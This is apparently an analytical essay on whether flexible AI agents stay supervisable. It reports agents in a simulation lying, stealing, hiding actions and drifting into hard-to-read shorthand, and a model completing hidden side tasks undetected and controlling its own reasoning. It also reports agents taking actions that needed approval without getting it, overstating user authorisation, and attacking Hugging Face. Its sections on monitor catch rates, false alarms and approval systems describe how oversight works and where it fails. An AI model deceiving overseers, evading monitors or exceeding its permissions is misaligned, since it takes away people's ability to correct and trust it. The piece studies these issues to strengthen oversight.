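Agents that work together for a long time may also develop their own way of writing. The most publicised example is Emergence World 2, a simulation by the New York startup Emergence to demonstrate how agents behave over long periods. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial in which agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide what they were doing and developed language that observers found hard to understand. Emergence, which sells help with building AI applications, designed and ran the simulation and interpreted the results.

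La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports how many messages observers couldn't follow in an experiment with eight worlds of ten agents each. In seven worlds all the agents ran on one model, and the eighth mixed models. The agents had a currency, reputation scores and a constitution they could amend.

| Model | Messages that observers couldn't follow |
|---|---|
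| Gemini 3.5 Flash | nearly 55% at the peak |
| GPT-5.5 | nearly 50% at the peak |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | over 40% at the peak |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | up to 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | mostly under 5% |

The three highest figures rose within the first few days. The agents in the Grok world died out on the fourth day. The Qwen and Mistral agents lived under the same rules and stayed readable, so living together for a long time doesn't by itself make agents hard to follow.

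A shared vocabulary does not make agents harder to supervise either. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post, reports that a Mistral agent warned its colleagues that "the ledger remembers", meaning that their actions were on record. Agents then used the phrase about 5,000 times. In the mixed world, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times for a check by someone with no stake in the result. A reader would need context to understand a Claude agent's statement that a paper had eaten "three cold hands", which meant that it had passed three such reviews. The post argues that this is dense shorthand rather than a code, and these examples support that.

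The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what the observers had read. A visitor to a hospital ward wouldn't understand many of the nurses' remarks, but would do much better after a week or with a glossary. A more useful test would be whether a reader with a glossary can predict what an agent will do next. Outsiders couldn't try this in September, because Emergence had published its settings and replays of the worlds but not the full transcripts.

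Developers have some control over such drift. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained agents to negotiate with each other without rewarding them for writing proper English, and the messages degenerated into repetitive strings. The researchers then changed the training to keep the language humanlike. Companies that use finished commercial models can't change the training, but they can tell their agents to write plainly and check whether the agents comply.

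#### Reasoning that people can still read

Drift in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, would matter more than slang between agents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), backed by prominent researchers at several organisations, warned that the ability to monitor this reasoning may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether models' reasoning gets harder to read with each release. Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Mythos 5.1 produced less reasoning that was hard to follow than Mythos 5 did, but slightly more than Opus 5.

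But readable reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is actually doing. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models so far at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That seems about right, since the tests measured what the model could do when asked, and Anthropic's monitoring of real use found no long-running deception.

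### What monitors would have caught

One clear warning sign in an agent's record may be enough for a supervisor to stop it, even if the supervisor doesn't understand the rest. In earlier research on monitoring, OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI expected this advantage to grow as agents' actions became more complex. For example, a deliberate fault is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code, but a supervisor can easily suspect one if the agent has written "Let's hack" in its reasoning.

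It seems the July agents could have been monitored this way. In OpenAI's retrospective test, its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. If that is right, neither the agents' flexibility nor their strange messages prevented oversight.

The result probably overstates how well the monitor works. OpenAI says it used its findings from the investigation to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that occurred. The test may therefore partly measure how well the monitor detects behaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

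A different objection, from Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is that detecting a problem in one transcript isn't the same as raising useful alarms across millions. If 100 runs in a million contain serious misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs will raise 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff who find nothing wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms may start to dismiss them too quickly. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the false-alarm rate needed to answer this objection.

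A large group does give a monitor more chances, however. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of the 53 agents that posted on the main message board in its first three hours, independently, it would have flagged at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵³ ≈ 93%.

The real probability would be lower if the agents all wrote in a way the monitor overlooked. Still, hundreds of agents that recruit each other in writing are easier to notice than one agent working quietly.

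Outside supervisors are in a weaker position than the company's own staff. Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. If so, regulators depend largely on what a company decides to publish.

#### The same model with other instructions

Attacks fell a hundredfold under OpenAI's commercial instructions and software, compared with the lighter, generic instructions it uses to test research models. This drop is also relevant to supervision. The commercial instructions for Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

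This preliminary result is the best evidence that people can keep a capable, flexible agent within limits without making it less capable. But the instructions and the software changed together, so the result doesn't show whether the agent chose to hold back or had fewer ways to cause trouble. The agent could also have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested.

### Asking a person first

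Companies often rely on human approval to control flexible agents. Approval works well if the agent asks at the right moment and describes the action honestly, and the person understands what they are approving.

Anthropic found weaknesses in how its agents ask for permission. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to take actions that required a person's approval without getting it, sometimes in clearly forbidden ways. In the rare cases that internal monitoring caught, it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. It was also more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it couldn't check. One of the July agents made the same mistake when it took another agent's "GO" as authorisation. But Mythos 5.1 explored its permissions without a reason slightly less often than Opus 5 did. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model oversteps because it is too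 eager to finish its tasks, rather than because it is seeking more control.

Limits in software help here because an agent can't use persuasion to get past a payment system that requires a real signature. The harder problem is that a person who has to approve every step of a long task will probably stop reading the requests. OpenAI's "auto-review" tries to reduce the number of requests by having a second model check only the actions that need special permissions. The second model blocks a risky action or asks the user about it. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the July incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript, but a user would still have had to reject them.

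Knowing when to stop and ask is a form of flexibility, because an agent that finds its task impossible has to give up its original plan before it can report the problem. OpenAI is now rewarding models in training when they correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. If this training works, the resulting agents will be more flexible than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and easier to supervise.

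### Separating flexibility from everything else

None of these studies varies flexibility alone and measures how well people can supervise the agents. The translation experiment and Emergence World 2 both compared different models, which also differ in knowledge, training and other ways. OpenAI's incident data come closer because they compare agents running on the same research model, which were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. But longer reasoning isn't quite the same as flexibility, and the comparison measured what the agents did, not how hard it was to notice.

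A direct test would use one model and one set of tasks. In half the runs, the agent would have to state its plan at the start and stop if a step failed. In the other half, it could change its plan at any point. The researchers would insert a harmful action into a known number of runs in each half, then give the unlabeled logs to people and automatic monitors. They would record the share of harmful actions caught, the time taken to catch them and the number of false alarms.

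The test would also need to compare logs of similar length, because an agent that keeps trying produces a longer log. If reviewers did worse only on the longer logs, better summaries might solve the problem. But if they still did worse when the logs were the same length, the changes of plan would be making the agent harder to follow, and a company might want its agents to announce each change before making it. The test should also count how often the rigid agents stopped, since somebody has to deal with every task they leave unfinished.
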